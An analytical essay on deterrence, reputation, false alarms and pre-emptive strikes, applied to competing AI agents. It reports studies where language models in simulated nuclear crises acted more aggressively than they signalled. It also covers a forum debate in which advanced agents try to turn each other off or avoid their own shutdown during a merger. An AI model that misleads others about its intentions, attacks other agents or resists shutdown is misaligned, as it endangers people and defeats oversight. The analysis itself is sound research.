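If everyone knows that B is yielding, its threats are useless. B will give way to the last challenger, since there is nobody left to deter. Challengers can work this out, so fighting the next-to-last one would not deter the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier challenger. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) recounts that Reinhard Selten derived this result in 1978 and found it implausible, because real challengers would surely take notice after watching several fights.

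Two papers resolved the paradox by introducing a small amount of doubt. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) made challengers slightly unsure of the defender's payoffs. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) showed that a firm may rationally fight early rivals at a loss because the reputation it earns keeps later ones away.

To see how much doubt B needs, let *b* be 0.5, so that a challenger moves in whenever it thinks B is less than 50 percent likely to fight. Let *r* be B's reputation, the probability challengers assign to B being an extreme firm type that likes fighting and always fights.

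With one challenger left, a yielding B gives way, so the chance of a fight is just *r*. The challenger stays away if *r* is above 0.5.

With two challengers left and *r* below 0.5, a yielding B fights just often enough that a fight raises its reputation to exactly 0.5. The last challenger is then indifferent between challenging and staying away, and stays away just often enough to make fighting and giving way equally good for B. B can't always give way, because a single fight would then convince the last challenger that B was firm, and B would gain more from deterring that challenger than it lost by fighting. Nor can B always fight, because a fight would then reveal nothing about whether it was firm, and the last challenger would come anyway.

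Let *f* be the total chance that B fights, whichever type it is. By Bayes' rule, B's reputation after a fight is *r*/*f*. Setting this to 0.5 gives *f* = 2*r*, so the next-to-last challenger stays away if 2*r* is above 0.5, which means *r* is above 0.25.

With *n* challengers left, B deters the next one if its reputation *r* is above *b*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *b* is 0.5, each additional challenger halves this threshold, which is about 1.6 percent when six remain and 0.8 percent when seven remain. A reputation of 1 percent is therefore enough to deter the next challenger as long as seven or more remain.

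In a series of 100 challengers, the first 94 stay away. The 95th moves in, and B fights it with probability 0.01/0.5<sup>5</sup>, or 32 percent. If B gives way, everyone learns that it is yielding, and the remaining five move in unopposed.

A perfect reading of a yielding B reduces *r* to zero, turning 99 percent certainty into complete certainty. Dilmé and Kolb confirm that every challenger then moves in and the defender always gives way. B loses the 94 quiet encounters it previously got without fighting, and the chance of at least one fight falls from 32 percent to zero. Perfect reading therefore brings peace but leaves the agent whose weakness it exposes worse off, much as it did yielding Bs in the base game.

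An imperfect reading does little damage to deterrence. Suppose that before the series starts, everyone sees one reading of B that is right 90 percent of the time. If it identifies B as yielding, *r* falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent, and B's protection lasts until nine encounters remain instead of six, so B loses three of its 94 quiet encounters. The overall chance of a fight at some point is still 29 percent.

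Repeated readings are a greater threat to B. Dilmé and Kolb study a defender whose type is partly revealed by public signals after every encounter. If the defender is the yielding type, the evidence against it tends to accumulate, wearing away any reputation it gains by fighting. They find a critical cost of fighting. Below it, even a small doubt can deter the early challengers if the series is long enough. Above it, some doubts are too small to deter anyone, however long the series. This holds even for an extremely patient defender, which would gain enormously from permanent deterrence.

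The outcome approaches Selten's as the signals approach perfect accuracy, and Kreps and Wilson's as they become uninformative. Dilmé and Kolb show that, between these extremes, signals that standard measures rank as more informative don't always weaken deterrence more. An assessor who learns that challengers have got better at reading B should expect B's threats to lose force eventually, but can't assume that each improvement weakens them.

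### When the truth harms the side it should help

The challengers do the reading in that game, so it is unsurprising that it hurts B. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) constructs games in which a reader who is on the defender's side and tells only the truth still leaves the defender worse off.

In one of them, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The attacker doesn't know the defender's type. The payoffs are as follows:

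| Attacker's choice | Strong defender gets | Attacker gets if defender is strong | Weak defender gets | Attacker gets if defender is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −2 | −10 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Without further information, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from not attacking. So it makes the minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whatever its type.

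The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5 if we add an AI that learns the defender's type, can prove it publicly, and wants to help the defender. If the defender is strong, the AI announces it, the attacker does not attack, and the defender gets 3 instead of 2. If the defender is weak, the AI would rather say nothing. But the attacker knows that the AI would have announced a strong defender, so it infers from the silence that the defender is weak. It then makes a major attack, and the defender gets −10.

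Although the AI makes no mistakes, the defender would be better off if the AI could bind itself never to speak and the attacker knew about the commitment. Mattsson and colleagues point out that this would restore the outcome that occurs without the AI. Intending to stay silent isn't enough, because the AI will want to speak as soon as it finds that the defender is strong.

The harm depends on the AI being well informed. If it learns the defender's type only some of the time, and the attacker knows how often, silence might mean that the AI has nothing to report. The attacker switches to a major attack only when a silent defender is less than 25 percent likely to be strong. This happens once the AI learns the type more than two thirds of the time. Up to that point, the AI raises the defender's average payoff from 2 to as much as 2.33. Just past it, the average drops to about −4. A defender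 could therefore keep improving its AI, see better results each time, and then do far worse after one more improvement.

In another of their games, the AI advises only the defender, who can guess which of two equally likely states is the true one or decline to guess. The defender loses 10 if it guesses wrong, so without advice it declines, and the attacker's best reply leaves it with 3. With the AI's advice, the defender guesses correctly, but the attacker foresees this and changes its action, which leaves the defender with 2. The defender can't recover the lost point by ignoring the advice, because declining to guess against the attacker's new action would give it only 1.

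These examples prove that such games exist, but Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs for that purpose, so the examples don't show how often real disputes have this structure. Both examples require the attacker to know that the defender has a capable adviser, so an assessor should ask what each side knows, including what it knows about the other's sources.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

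The theory assumes agents that follow long chains of reasoning about each other's beliefs. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) examined how language models manage their own threats and reputations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

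On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then declared an intention, called a signal, and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received descriptions of the options but not their scores, which Payne set on a scale from −95 to 1,000. The simulation occasionally replaced an action at the nuclear levels with a more extreme one, and only the side that had chosen the original action knew the change was an accident.

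Payne measured credibility by having the models rate each other on whether recent signals had matched actions and whether the opponent followed through on its threats and stated aims. Payne also counted how often an action fell within 50 points of its signal, which happened 75 percent of the time for GPT-5.2, 72 percent for Claude and 50 percent for Gemini.

At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but it went further than it had announced in 70 percent of cases at middle levels and 60 percent at high levels. Its average hides this difference, so anyone who judged Claude by that average, or by its honesty when little was at stake, would be misled about its conduct at higher stakes.

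GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint. In games without a deadline, it announced moderate steps and took them, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. It lost all four of these games against the other models. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of those, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini forecast that it would stay below the nuclear threshold, but GPT-5.2 ordered a series of nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini's forecast fit GPT-5.2's record, but that record came from turns when GPT-5.2 still had time to recover.

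Opponents seldom backed down after a threat. They de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of 285 conditional threats, and after 14 or 18 percent of nuclear strikes, depending on which of Payne's counts one uses. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often models de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

### Did credibility speed up escalation?

One of Payne's headline findings is that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict instead of deterring it. The evidence comes from the three games that models played against their own copies:

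| Pair | Mutual credibility | First nuclear step | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The Claude pair shows that two agents who believe each other's threats can still escalate quickly. Each may take the other's resolve as a reason to move first and hard. But the GPT-5.2 pair was just as credible and never went beyond announcing that it might consider nuclear weapons, and the pair with low credibility took a nuclear step earliest. With one game per pair and a different model in each, the table can't show that credibility caused these differences. All three games are consistent with a more modest conclusion, that credibility makes an agent's intentions believable and what follows depends on whether those intentions are aggressive.

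The rules may also explain much of the escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won the game. A threat to destroy cities had limited effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. In some scenarios, the models were told that backing down would bring a cascade of defections or challenges. The scoring also gave the models little reason to choose any of the eight concessions on offer, and no model ever did, which Payne found striking.

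In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let AI players set their own aims and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. In two versions of a border crisis, the players resolved the crisis without war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. In a third version, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear. They suspect that the objectives in such games drive escalation more than the models' dispositions do, but acknowledge that their few runs of each version can't settle the question.

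*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) looks to the training data for an explanation. Published work on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it. A model trained on these texts may have learned how strategists write about crises, which may differ from how the model would act with real resources at stake. The paper's main objection is that such games provide evidence about language models, not people. That matters less for judging an encounter between two AI agents, although it remains unclear whether a model behaves the same way outside a game.

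Small changes in presentation can also alter the results. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a board game in which launching a nuclear weapon was always the winning move and varied only the language of the prompt. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which reviews this research, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. The review also cites work in which models made different decisions when the same crisis was run again. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models tested escalated more when a prompt primed them to think about coercion, and emphasizing legal and moral norms strongly reduced escalation.

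League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying only whether the players have assigned goals and whether they choose from a menu. If assigned goals matter most, an assessor predicting how an agent will respond to a threat should find out what its owner has told it to achieve, and whether it can achieve that without winning the dispute.

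## Judging whether either side will strike first

Two agents that don't want to fight can still do so if each expects the other to attack. Suppose A and B can each lock the other out of the data centre's scheduler, and whichever acts first loses much less work. A might strike first because it expects B to strike soon (a pre-emptive strike) or to grow stronger (a preventive strike). Inferring each other's values more accurately can stop or cause pre-emptive strikes, but it has little effect on preventive ones.

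### Reciprocal fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two people's fears of each other could build into an attack even if both were rational. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

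In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, each side starts with a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, whether through irrationality, unusual values or accident. Each side gets 1 from peace, 0.5 from a successful surprise attack, −0.5 from being attacked by surprise, and 0 if both attack at once. If both sides have a 20 percent chance of attacking wrongly, holding back gives each an average of 0.64 and attacking gives 0.4, so both hold back. If one side's chance rises to 80 percent, the other averages 0.1 by attacking and −0.14 by holding back. The other side therefore attacks, and the first side, foreseeing this, attacks too.

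In this example, fear adds nothing to the original risk below the tipping point of 50 percent, and war is certain above it. If both sides know the underlying chances, suspicions don't build up gradually, although Schelling had expected them to. They can build up when each side acts on private and fallible evidence about the other, the kind of evidence that value inference supplies.

### False alarms

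Suppose A and B each choose between waiting and striking. An agent without hostile aims has these payoffs:

| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0 | −10 |
| It strikes | −2 | −6 |

If *p* is the chance that the other side strikes, the average payoff is −10*p* for waiting and −2(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or −2 − 4*p*, for striking. Striking is better when *p* is above one third.

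Suppose 5 percent of agents are hostile and always strike. If harmless agents wait, each faces a 5 percent chance of attack, far below the threshold of one third, so peace can hold between them. A harmless agent then loses 0.5 on average, all of it from attacks by hostile agents. It is also an equilibrium for every agent to strike, because an agent that is sure it will be attacked does better by striking.

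Now suppose each agent can judge with 90 percent accuracy whether the other is hostile, but doesn't know how the other has judged it. Out of 1,000 agents, A would judge 45 of the 50 hostile ones to be hostile, but also 95 of the 950 harmless ones. So when A judges B to be hostile, the chance that B is hostile is only 32 percent, just below the threshold.

But B is also reading A. If harmless agents strike whenever they get a hostile reading, a harmless B has a 10 percent chance of misreading A and striking. The total chance that B attacks is then 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.1, or 39 percent, so A should strike on a hostile reading. B reasons the same way, so the expectation that agents will strike on hostile readings becomes self-fulfilling. If the two agents' errors are independent, two harmless agents clash with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent.

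A peaceful equilibrium also exists at 90 percent accuracy. If harmless agents ignore their alarms, the only danger to A after an alarm is the 32 percent chance that B is hostile, so A should ignore the alarm too. The next table shows what happens if harmless agents act on their alarms instead.

| Reading accuracy | Chance that an agent read as hostile is hostile | Chance that it attacks | Chance that two harmless agents clash | Harmless agent's average payoff |
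|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 34% | 36% | −2.39 |
| 90% | 32% | 39% | 19% | −1.40 |
| 95% | 50% | 53% | 10% | −0.87 |
| 99% | 84% | 84% | 2% | −0.42 |

Once accuracy passes about 90.5 percent, an alarm alone puts the chance of hostility above one third. Each agent then strikes on an alarm even if it knows that the other would ignore one, so the peaceful equilibrium disappears. Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 percent therefore cuts clashes between harmless agents from 19 to 10 percent if the agents were already acting on alarms, but raises them from zero to 10 percent if they were ignoring alarms. In the second case, harmless agents end up worse off than with no reading at all. At 99 percent accuracy, they do slightly better than with no reading, because they usually detect hostile agents and seldom mistake each other for one.

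Several things might decide which equilibrium two agents reach at 90 percent. An agent that has no idea what to expect, and so puts the chance of a strike at 50 percent, will strike because that is above the threshold. A record of alarms that passed without an attack would make a strike less likely. Talking might also help, since each harmless agent is better off ignoring alarms if the other does. Schelling notes that two such players could reach an informal agreement that neither has a reason to break, provided both know the underlying risks.

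They could also check twice. If each strikes only when two independent readings both indicate hostility, its false-alarm rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, and harmless agents clash 2 percent of the time. But each then misses 19 percent of hostile agents instead of 10 percent. A second reading helps much less if the same feature of B's behaviour misleads A both times.

### How jumpy should an agent be?

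Agents can usually choose how much evidence to require before striking. Schelling applies this to military warning systems, which can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. At a given level of spending, reducing one error generally increases the other. A side that fears attack more will accept more false alarms, which gives its opponent more reason to fear attack, and the opponent may then accept more false alarms too.

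Suppose each agent in the strike example can use either a sensitive reader, which catches 90 percent of hostile agents and misreads 10 percent of harmless ones as hostile, or a strict reader, which catches 25 percent and misreads 2 percent. A does slightly better with the strict reader if B uses it too, but better with the sensitive reader if B uses that one, because B is then more likely to attack by mistake. The agents can therefore settle on both using the strict reader, where harmless agents lose an average of 0.68, or both using the sensitive one, where they lose an average of 1.40.

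The two sides would lose only 0.5 if both ignored their readers, but each could then gain about 0.01 by secretly using the strict one. Schelling's model gives a similar result. If two equally trustworthy sides had to have identical warning systems, they would do best to agree to have none, but when each chooses its own, both adopt sensitive ones.

Such an agreement is hard to enforce because how long an agent will wait to be sure depends on its future decisions, which nobody can inspect. An agent that must also fear third parties it cannot observe has less reason to agree. Schelling therefore suggests changes that both sides can see, such as reducing one's own ability to make a surprise attack or paying to improve a rival's warning system. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy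 it for him. But he warns that some technical improvements to warning systems would lead each side to accept more false alarms.

### When hostility comes in degrees

The strike example has only two kinds of agent, but *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) lets agents vary continuously in how willing they are to act aggressively. Two countries decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building has a private cost *c*. A country that builds alone gains *μ*, and one that does not build when its rival does loses *d*. The strike example is this game with *c* = 6, *μ* = 4 and *d* = 10.

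A hostile country is one whose cost is below *μ*, so it builds whatever its rival does. Suppose *μ* is 0.4, *d* is 10, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, so that 5 percent of countries are again hostile. If only those build, the expected benefit of building is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.88, so every country with a cost below 0.88 should build, which is 11 percent of them. If 11 percent build, 18 percent should, and repeating the calculation gives 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 percent, and finally all of them. The only equilibrium is an arms race, although 95 percent of countries would prefer that nobody armed.

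In the strike example, peace was still possible with the same 5 percent because every harmless agent had a cost of 6. A 5 percent chance of attack would have led agents with costs up to 4.3 to strike, but there weren't any. An assessor therefore needs to know how many agents are nearly hostile as well as how many are hostile. Baliga and Sjöström show that when hostile types are very rare, fear leads every country to arm if *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* at every cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of types with costs up to *c*. If hardly any types have low costs, the condition fails and some countries can stay unarmed.

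Countries that would not arm even against an armed rival also limit the spread. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) presents a simpler version of the model in which costs can exceed *d*. If costs in this example are distributed evenly from 0 to 12, 3 percent of countries are hostile and 17 percent build.

Public knowledge of one side's values can be enough to stop the spread. If everyone knows that B's cost is 3, A knows that B won't build unless it is afraid of A. All but the hostile types of A can then safely hold back, which leaves B facing only a 5 percent risk, so B holds back as well. This doesn't work if A reads B's values privately, because B must also know that A knows them.

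### What talk can achieve

As in Fearon's model, words alone seem unlikely to help, because every country would claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find an equilibrium in which talk is informative. Each country says either "Hawk" or "Dove" before deciding. In the example with costs from 0 to 8, countries fall into three groups:

- The toughest 19 percent, including all the hostile ones, say "Dove" and then build.
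- The next 17 percent say "Hawk". They build if the rival says "Dove" and hold back if it says "Hawk" too.
- The most peaceful 64 percent say "Dove". They hold back if the rival says the same and build if it says "Hawk".

The middle group most wants to match what the rival does. Saying "Hawk" makes the rival more likely to build, but it also lets the country know what to expect. Two countries that both say "Hawk" can trust each other because hostile countries never say it, since they gain more by posing as doves and arming against peaceful rivals.

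The peaceful countries benefit because the middle group has identified itself. After two dovish messages, a country faces a 23 percent risk, enough to make it build if its cost is below about 2.6. But every country with a cost between 1.5 and 2.9 was in the middle group, so none of the remaining countries would build because of this risk alone. Both sides now stay unarmed in 44 percent of encounters, compared with none without talk. If *μ* were 0.04, only 0.5 percent of countries would be hostile, and both sides would stay unarmed in about 73 percent of encounters. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this share approaches 100 percent as hostile types become rarer.

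There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages, and some dovish messages are lies. In 1935, for example, Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of Britain's without intending to comply. Talk also fails if striking first is so advantageous that most agents would do it against a peaceful rival. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk cannot solve a problem caused by a faulty warning system. The strike example partly supports this. Talk could help two agents agree to ignore alarms that are 90 percent accurate, but if the alarms were 95 percent accurate, each agent would break the agreement.

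Reassurance can work where words alone don't if the sender has to give something up to offer it. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), agents learn about past encounters from their predecessors, and some make such a sacrifice to send a reassuring signal after an alarming encounter. This makes conflict less likely to start. But if the signals may leak, failed attempts at reconciliation can go on public record, and conflicts that start last longer.

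More openness can invite an attack. In the 2011 paper, Baliga and Sjöström consider a small country that may or may not have dangerous weapons and a large one that may attack it. A fearful attacker wants to destroy the weapons, and a greedy one wants to seize the country's resources if the country is undefended. Suppose the fearful type attacks if it thinks the country is more than 60 percent likely to be armed, and the greedy type attacks if it thinks the likelihood is less than 40 percent. A country that doesn't know which type it faces can run a weapons programme with a 50 percent chance of success and keep the result secret, and neither type attacks. If inspectors revealed the result, the fearful type would attack if the programme had succeeded, and the greedy type would attack if it had failed. Secrecy is useful here because the country is unsure of the attacker's values, although the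 secret itself concerns weapons.

### Waiting for the attack to begin

So far, A has tried to work out whether B is hostile. It could instead try to detect when B is about to attack. Maina-Kilaas, Montañez and colleagues tested this in simulations at Harvey Mudd College (*The Hero's Dilemma*, 2021).

A "hero" hides from an adversary for ten time steps. By default, the adversary has a 10 percent chance of finding the hero at each step. Once it does, it prepares for a few steps and then attacks, with a 70 percent chance of killing the hero. The hero's attacks succeed 50 percent of the time, or 70 percent if the adversary hasn't found it. The perceptive hero stays hidden until the adversary starts preparing, then strikes before the attack lands. Other heroes never attack, attack immediately, attack at random, or only retaliate.

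The perceptive hero had the best chance of survival in most settings, over 50,000 simulations of each. In one comparison where surprise gave no bonus, it survived about 80 percent of the time and the others about 60 percent. It did better mainly by avoiding unnecessary fights. With the default settings, the adversary has a 35 percent chance of never finding a hidden hero. A control hero that attacked about as often, but without regard to the adversary's intentions, did worse, so caution alone doesn't explain the result. The adversary also survived more often against the perceptive hero than against one that always attacked.

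Attacking immediately worked better when the adversary was very likely to find the hero, when the hero's attacks were very strong, or when surprise gave a large bonus. The perceptive hero also lost its advantage if the adversary could attack within one or two steps of finding it, because the hero could no longer strike first.

The simulations leave out most of what makes fear spread. The hero never misreads the adversary, and an adversary that finds the hero always attacks. The adversary doesn't try to infer the hero's intentions, so it cannot misread the hero's preparations as a sign of attack and strike first. The results are therefore evidence that accurate warning is valuable, but they provide little evidence about how two fallible agents would judge each other's intentions.

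Accurate warning would also help in the strike example. Suppose each agent detects half of all attacks in time to fight back, which turns a surprise attack into a mutual strike. Striking a waiting agent then gives −4 on average instead of −2, and waiting when the other strikes gives −8 instead of −10. The threshold for striking rises from one third to two thirds, so the 39 percent risk at 90 percent accuracy no longer justifies an attack. This works only if the detector seldom gives false alarms.

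### A strike that reading cannot prevent

Two agents that know each other's values perfectly may still fight if one is becoming weaker relative to the other. Suppose A and B compete for the use of a block of processors in each of two months, and each month's use is worth 1 to either agent. A would win a fight in the first month with probability 0.7, but B's owner is adding staff and equipment, so A's chance will fall to 0.3 in the second. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner of a fight in the first month gets the block for both months.

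If A fights now, it gets 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 on average. In the first month, B can concede at most the whole block, worth 1. In the second month, a fight would give A only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so B doesn't need to offer more than that. A therefore gets at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 in peace and does better to strike now.

The fight wastes 0.2 in total. B gets 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from it, so both would prefer any settlement that gave A between 1.3 and 1.5 over the two months. For example, B could give up the first block and promise A at least 0.3 of the second. But in the second month B could offer 0.2 and keep the extra 0.1, and A would have to accept. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) describes the general pattern, in which the currently weaker side has to promise its rival as much as the rival could secure by using its power immediately. If power shifts far and fast enough, the side that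 made the promise is certain to want to break it later.

B could also promise to limit its growth so that A's chance of winning never fell below 0.4. A could then get 1.3 in peace and would have no reason to strike. Either promise would work if B could bind itself to keep it. The example also assumes that B makes the offer in the second month. If A made the offer, A could demand 0.4, because B would get only 0.6 by fighting, and the two could settle peacefully.

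Making the fight more destructive may not stop A from striking. If each side lost 0.3 by fighting instead of 0.1, A would get 1.1 by fighting now. But its position in the second month would also be worse by 0.2, so it would get at most 1.0 in peace and would still strike. Increasing the loss lowers A's payoffs from fighting and from peace equally until the loss exceeds 0.3, and A stops preferring to fight only when the loss reaches 0.4.

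Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar cancellation in a race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. If a disaster would harm both competitors equally whoever deployed first, its size doesn't affect which of them wants to go first. In Tan's model, a worse potential disaster makes a reckless race possible under more conditions. This result depends on each side expecting the other to deploy anyway. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the sides decide whether to race before the race starts, and the threat of a severe enough disaster can deter both. Among other remedies, Tan suggests sharing the prize with the loser, as B's promise to A would do.

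Whether A can observe B's growth matters more here than whether A can read B's values. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises a result from Monteiro's work with Alexandre Debs. If a state's rivals could perfectly observe a deliberate build-up of its power, the state would expect them to attack and so would hold back. Preventive war over such a build-up therefore requires uncertainty about whether it is happening. When power shifts for reasons nobody chose, such as economic growth, observing the shift clearly doesn't remove the risk of war.

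### Telling the two fears apart

An assessor who thinks A might strike first needs to know why, because the remedies differ. The models suggest what to look for:

| | Fear of hostility | Fear of a power shift |
|---|---|---|
| Who considers striking | Either side, and often both | The side that expects to lose ground |
| When the danger is greatest | After an alarm or an ambiguous move | Before the other side's gains arrive |
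| What A tries to find out | B's aims, and whether B is preparing to attack | How fast B is growing |
| What A asks for | Reassurance, or more warning time | Limits on growth, or a guaranteed future share |
| Effect of proof that B is harmless today | A has no reason to strike | A may still strike |

The last row gives the clearest test. An assessor who can run copies of A could show one copy convincing evidence that B has no hostile aims, and another a forecast in which B stops growing. If only the first copy decides to wait, A fears B's hostility. If only the second copy does, A fears B's growth. This assumes that A believes what it is shown and doesn't recognise the test.

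Which side wants to strike is a less reliable guide. In the standard models, a rising side does better to wait, but Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that some weak and rising states have gone to war, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Current strength can also mislead, because A's incentive to strike depends on how strong it expects B to become. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* identifies this as the main difficulty in testing the theory on real wars, since records of power don't show what leaders expected. An AI agent's own forecasts and plans would be better evidence of what it expects than a count of each side's processors.

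A side can fear both that its rival will attack and that its rival will grow stronger. Thucydides attributed the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. In his account, Corinthian envoys told the Spartans that Athens would attack them, and that if they waited they would face a much stronger enemy. Proof that Athens was peaceful at the time would have answered the first warning but not the second.

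## Testing the claim that advanced agents must be hostile to one another

Some people argue that reading does not matter, because two sufficiently advanced agents can never be sure of each other's values and will therefore always fight. If so, an assessor could predict the outcome knowing only that A and B were both capable. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong made this argument in June 2017, under the post *Self-modification as a game theory problem*.

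### Values that nobody can prove

Suppose B tells A what it values and sends its source code as proof. A can't tell whether B runs that code. The commenter argued that an agent could fake any such proof, that proving one's values gets harder as both agents become more advanced, and that each would therefore do best to destroy the other. The commenter concluded that "any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war with each other", where "war" meant trying to turn the other agent off, but admitted that this put it too strongly.

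Doubt about B doesn't by itself justify attacking it. In the strike example, 5 percent of agents were hostile, but striking made sense only if the chance of an attack was above one third.

The argument is much stronger if the loser loses everything permanently. Suppose we increase both losses from being attacked by the same factor and keep the loss from an unnecessary strike at 2. A 5 percent chance of attack then justifies striking if the loss from being attacked while waiting is more than 95, rather than the original 10. An agent with plans for the next million years might well consider its own destruction 50 times as bad as an unnecessary strike, which would make that loss 100. The claim can therefore hold even if A has only a small doubt about B, provided that the possible loss is enormous and that striking would do A little harm and is likely to work.

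The claim also holds only if faking improves faster than checking. According to the original post, an agent can't fully understand another agent as powerful and complex as itself. That is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the doubt grows as both become more capable, since A gets better at checking while B gets better at faking. Some evidence also doesn't depend on how clever the faker is. In the base game, a yielding B that had to give up more than 0.3 to look firm would be worse off for doing it, even if its imitation were flawless.

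### Settling by the odds

Another participant in the exchange replied that war wastes resources, so rational agents would work out its likely outcome and divide the resources in that proportion. Alternatively, they could merge by agreeing on a design for a joint successor, building it where both could watch, gradually transferring their resources to it, and shutting themselves down. The successor would pursue a weighted sum of their goals, with the weights set by bargaining. If one agent had a weapon that could ruin half of what the other valued, its goals would get a larger weight even if it never used the weapon.

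This reply works well even when the agents' values are opaque. A split that gives A a share equal to its chance of winning a fight always lies in the bargaining range. The agents need to agree on that chance, but neither needs to know what the other wants, only that both would lose something by fighting. In the base game, this is the even split, which every type prefers to fighting.

They still have to agree to use such a rule. If A can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand and half of Bs are the yielding type, A averages 0.65 by demanding 0.9, so it would turn down an even split. A merger also requires each agent to keep its side of the deal. The participant who proposed merging thought the process could be designed so that any cheating would help the other side. A sceptic replied that if both agents have to shut down at the same moment, either could gain by staying on. Transferring resources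 a little at a time would limit what either could gain by cheating at any one step.

A critic in the exchange added that basing a settlement on each side's odds of winning a conflict rewards agents for building weapons. The reply was that the agents would foresee the arms race and include its result in the terms. This answer works only if the agents meet before they have armed.

### Hidden advantages

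Settling by the odds fails if the agents disagree about the odds. Suppose A has found a flaw in B's defences that raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A expects 0.7 from fighting. B doesn't know about the flaw, so it expects 0.4 from fighting and will concede at most 0.6. A therefore fights, although any split that gave A between 0.7 and 0.9 would have been better for both. A can't just tell B about the flaw, because B would repair it.

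B could promise in advance to give A a share that matched its true odds if A demonstrated an advantage. A would then show B the flaw and get 0.8 without a fight. But by asking for the promise, A reveals that there may be something to find. Suppose B searches for the flaw while they negotiate, and they split evenly if B repairs it first. A does better by negotiating only if B's chance of finding it is less than one in three. Participants in the exchange also objected that the hidden advantage might itself be a way of cheating on promises, and that B might have to reveal secrets of its own to show that its promise was binding.

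The three positions rest on different premises:

| Position | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Advanced agents will fight | Faking beats checking, a small doubt justifies a strike, and a strike will probably work |
| They will settle or merge | They agree on who would win, and each can bind itself to the deal |
| Hidden advantages will prevent this | Revealing an advantage destroys it, and no promise to pay for it is believable beforehand |

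The argument from hidden advantages is about what an agent can do, not what it wants. If it is right, A and B could know each other's values perfectly and still fight because of a flaw that only A knows about. It is a good objection to the claim that rational agents always settle, but it doesn't support the claim that opaque values make them fight.

### The Dark Forest

The Dark Forest argument, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, applies similar reasoning to civilisations. It holds that a civilisation that detects another should destroy it at once, because neither can tell whether the other is peaceful. Even if civilisations A and B are both peaceful, A doesn't know whether B thinks A is peaceful, or whether B thinks A trusts B, and they are too far apart to settle these doubts. The novel calls this a chain of suspicion. It adds that a weak civilisation's technology may suddenly advance,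 so the fear of a power shift adds to the fear of an attack.

The chain of suspicion is a weaker argument for hostility than it sounds. In Schelling's model of reciprocal fear, suspicions about suspicions added nothing to the original risk if both sides knew that risk and it was below the tipping point. The case for hostility depends on how likely a civilisation assumes an attack to be when it has almost no evidence.

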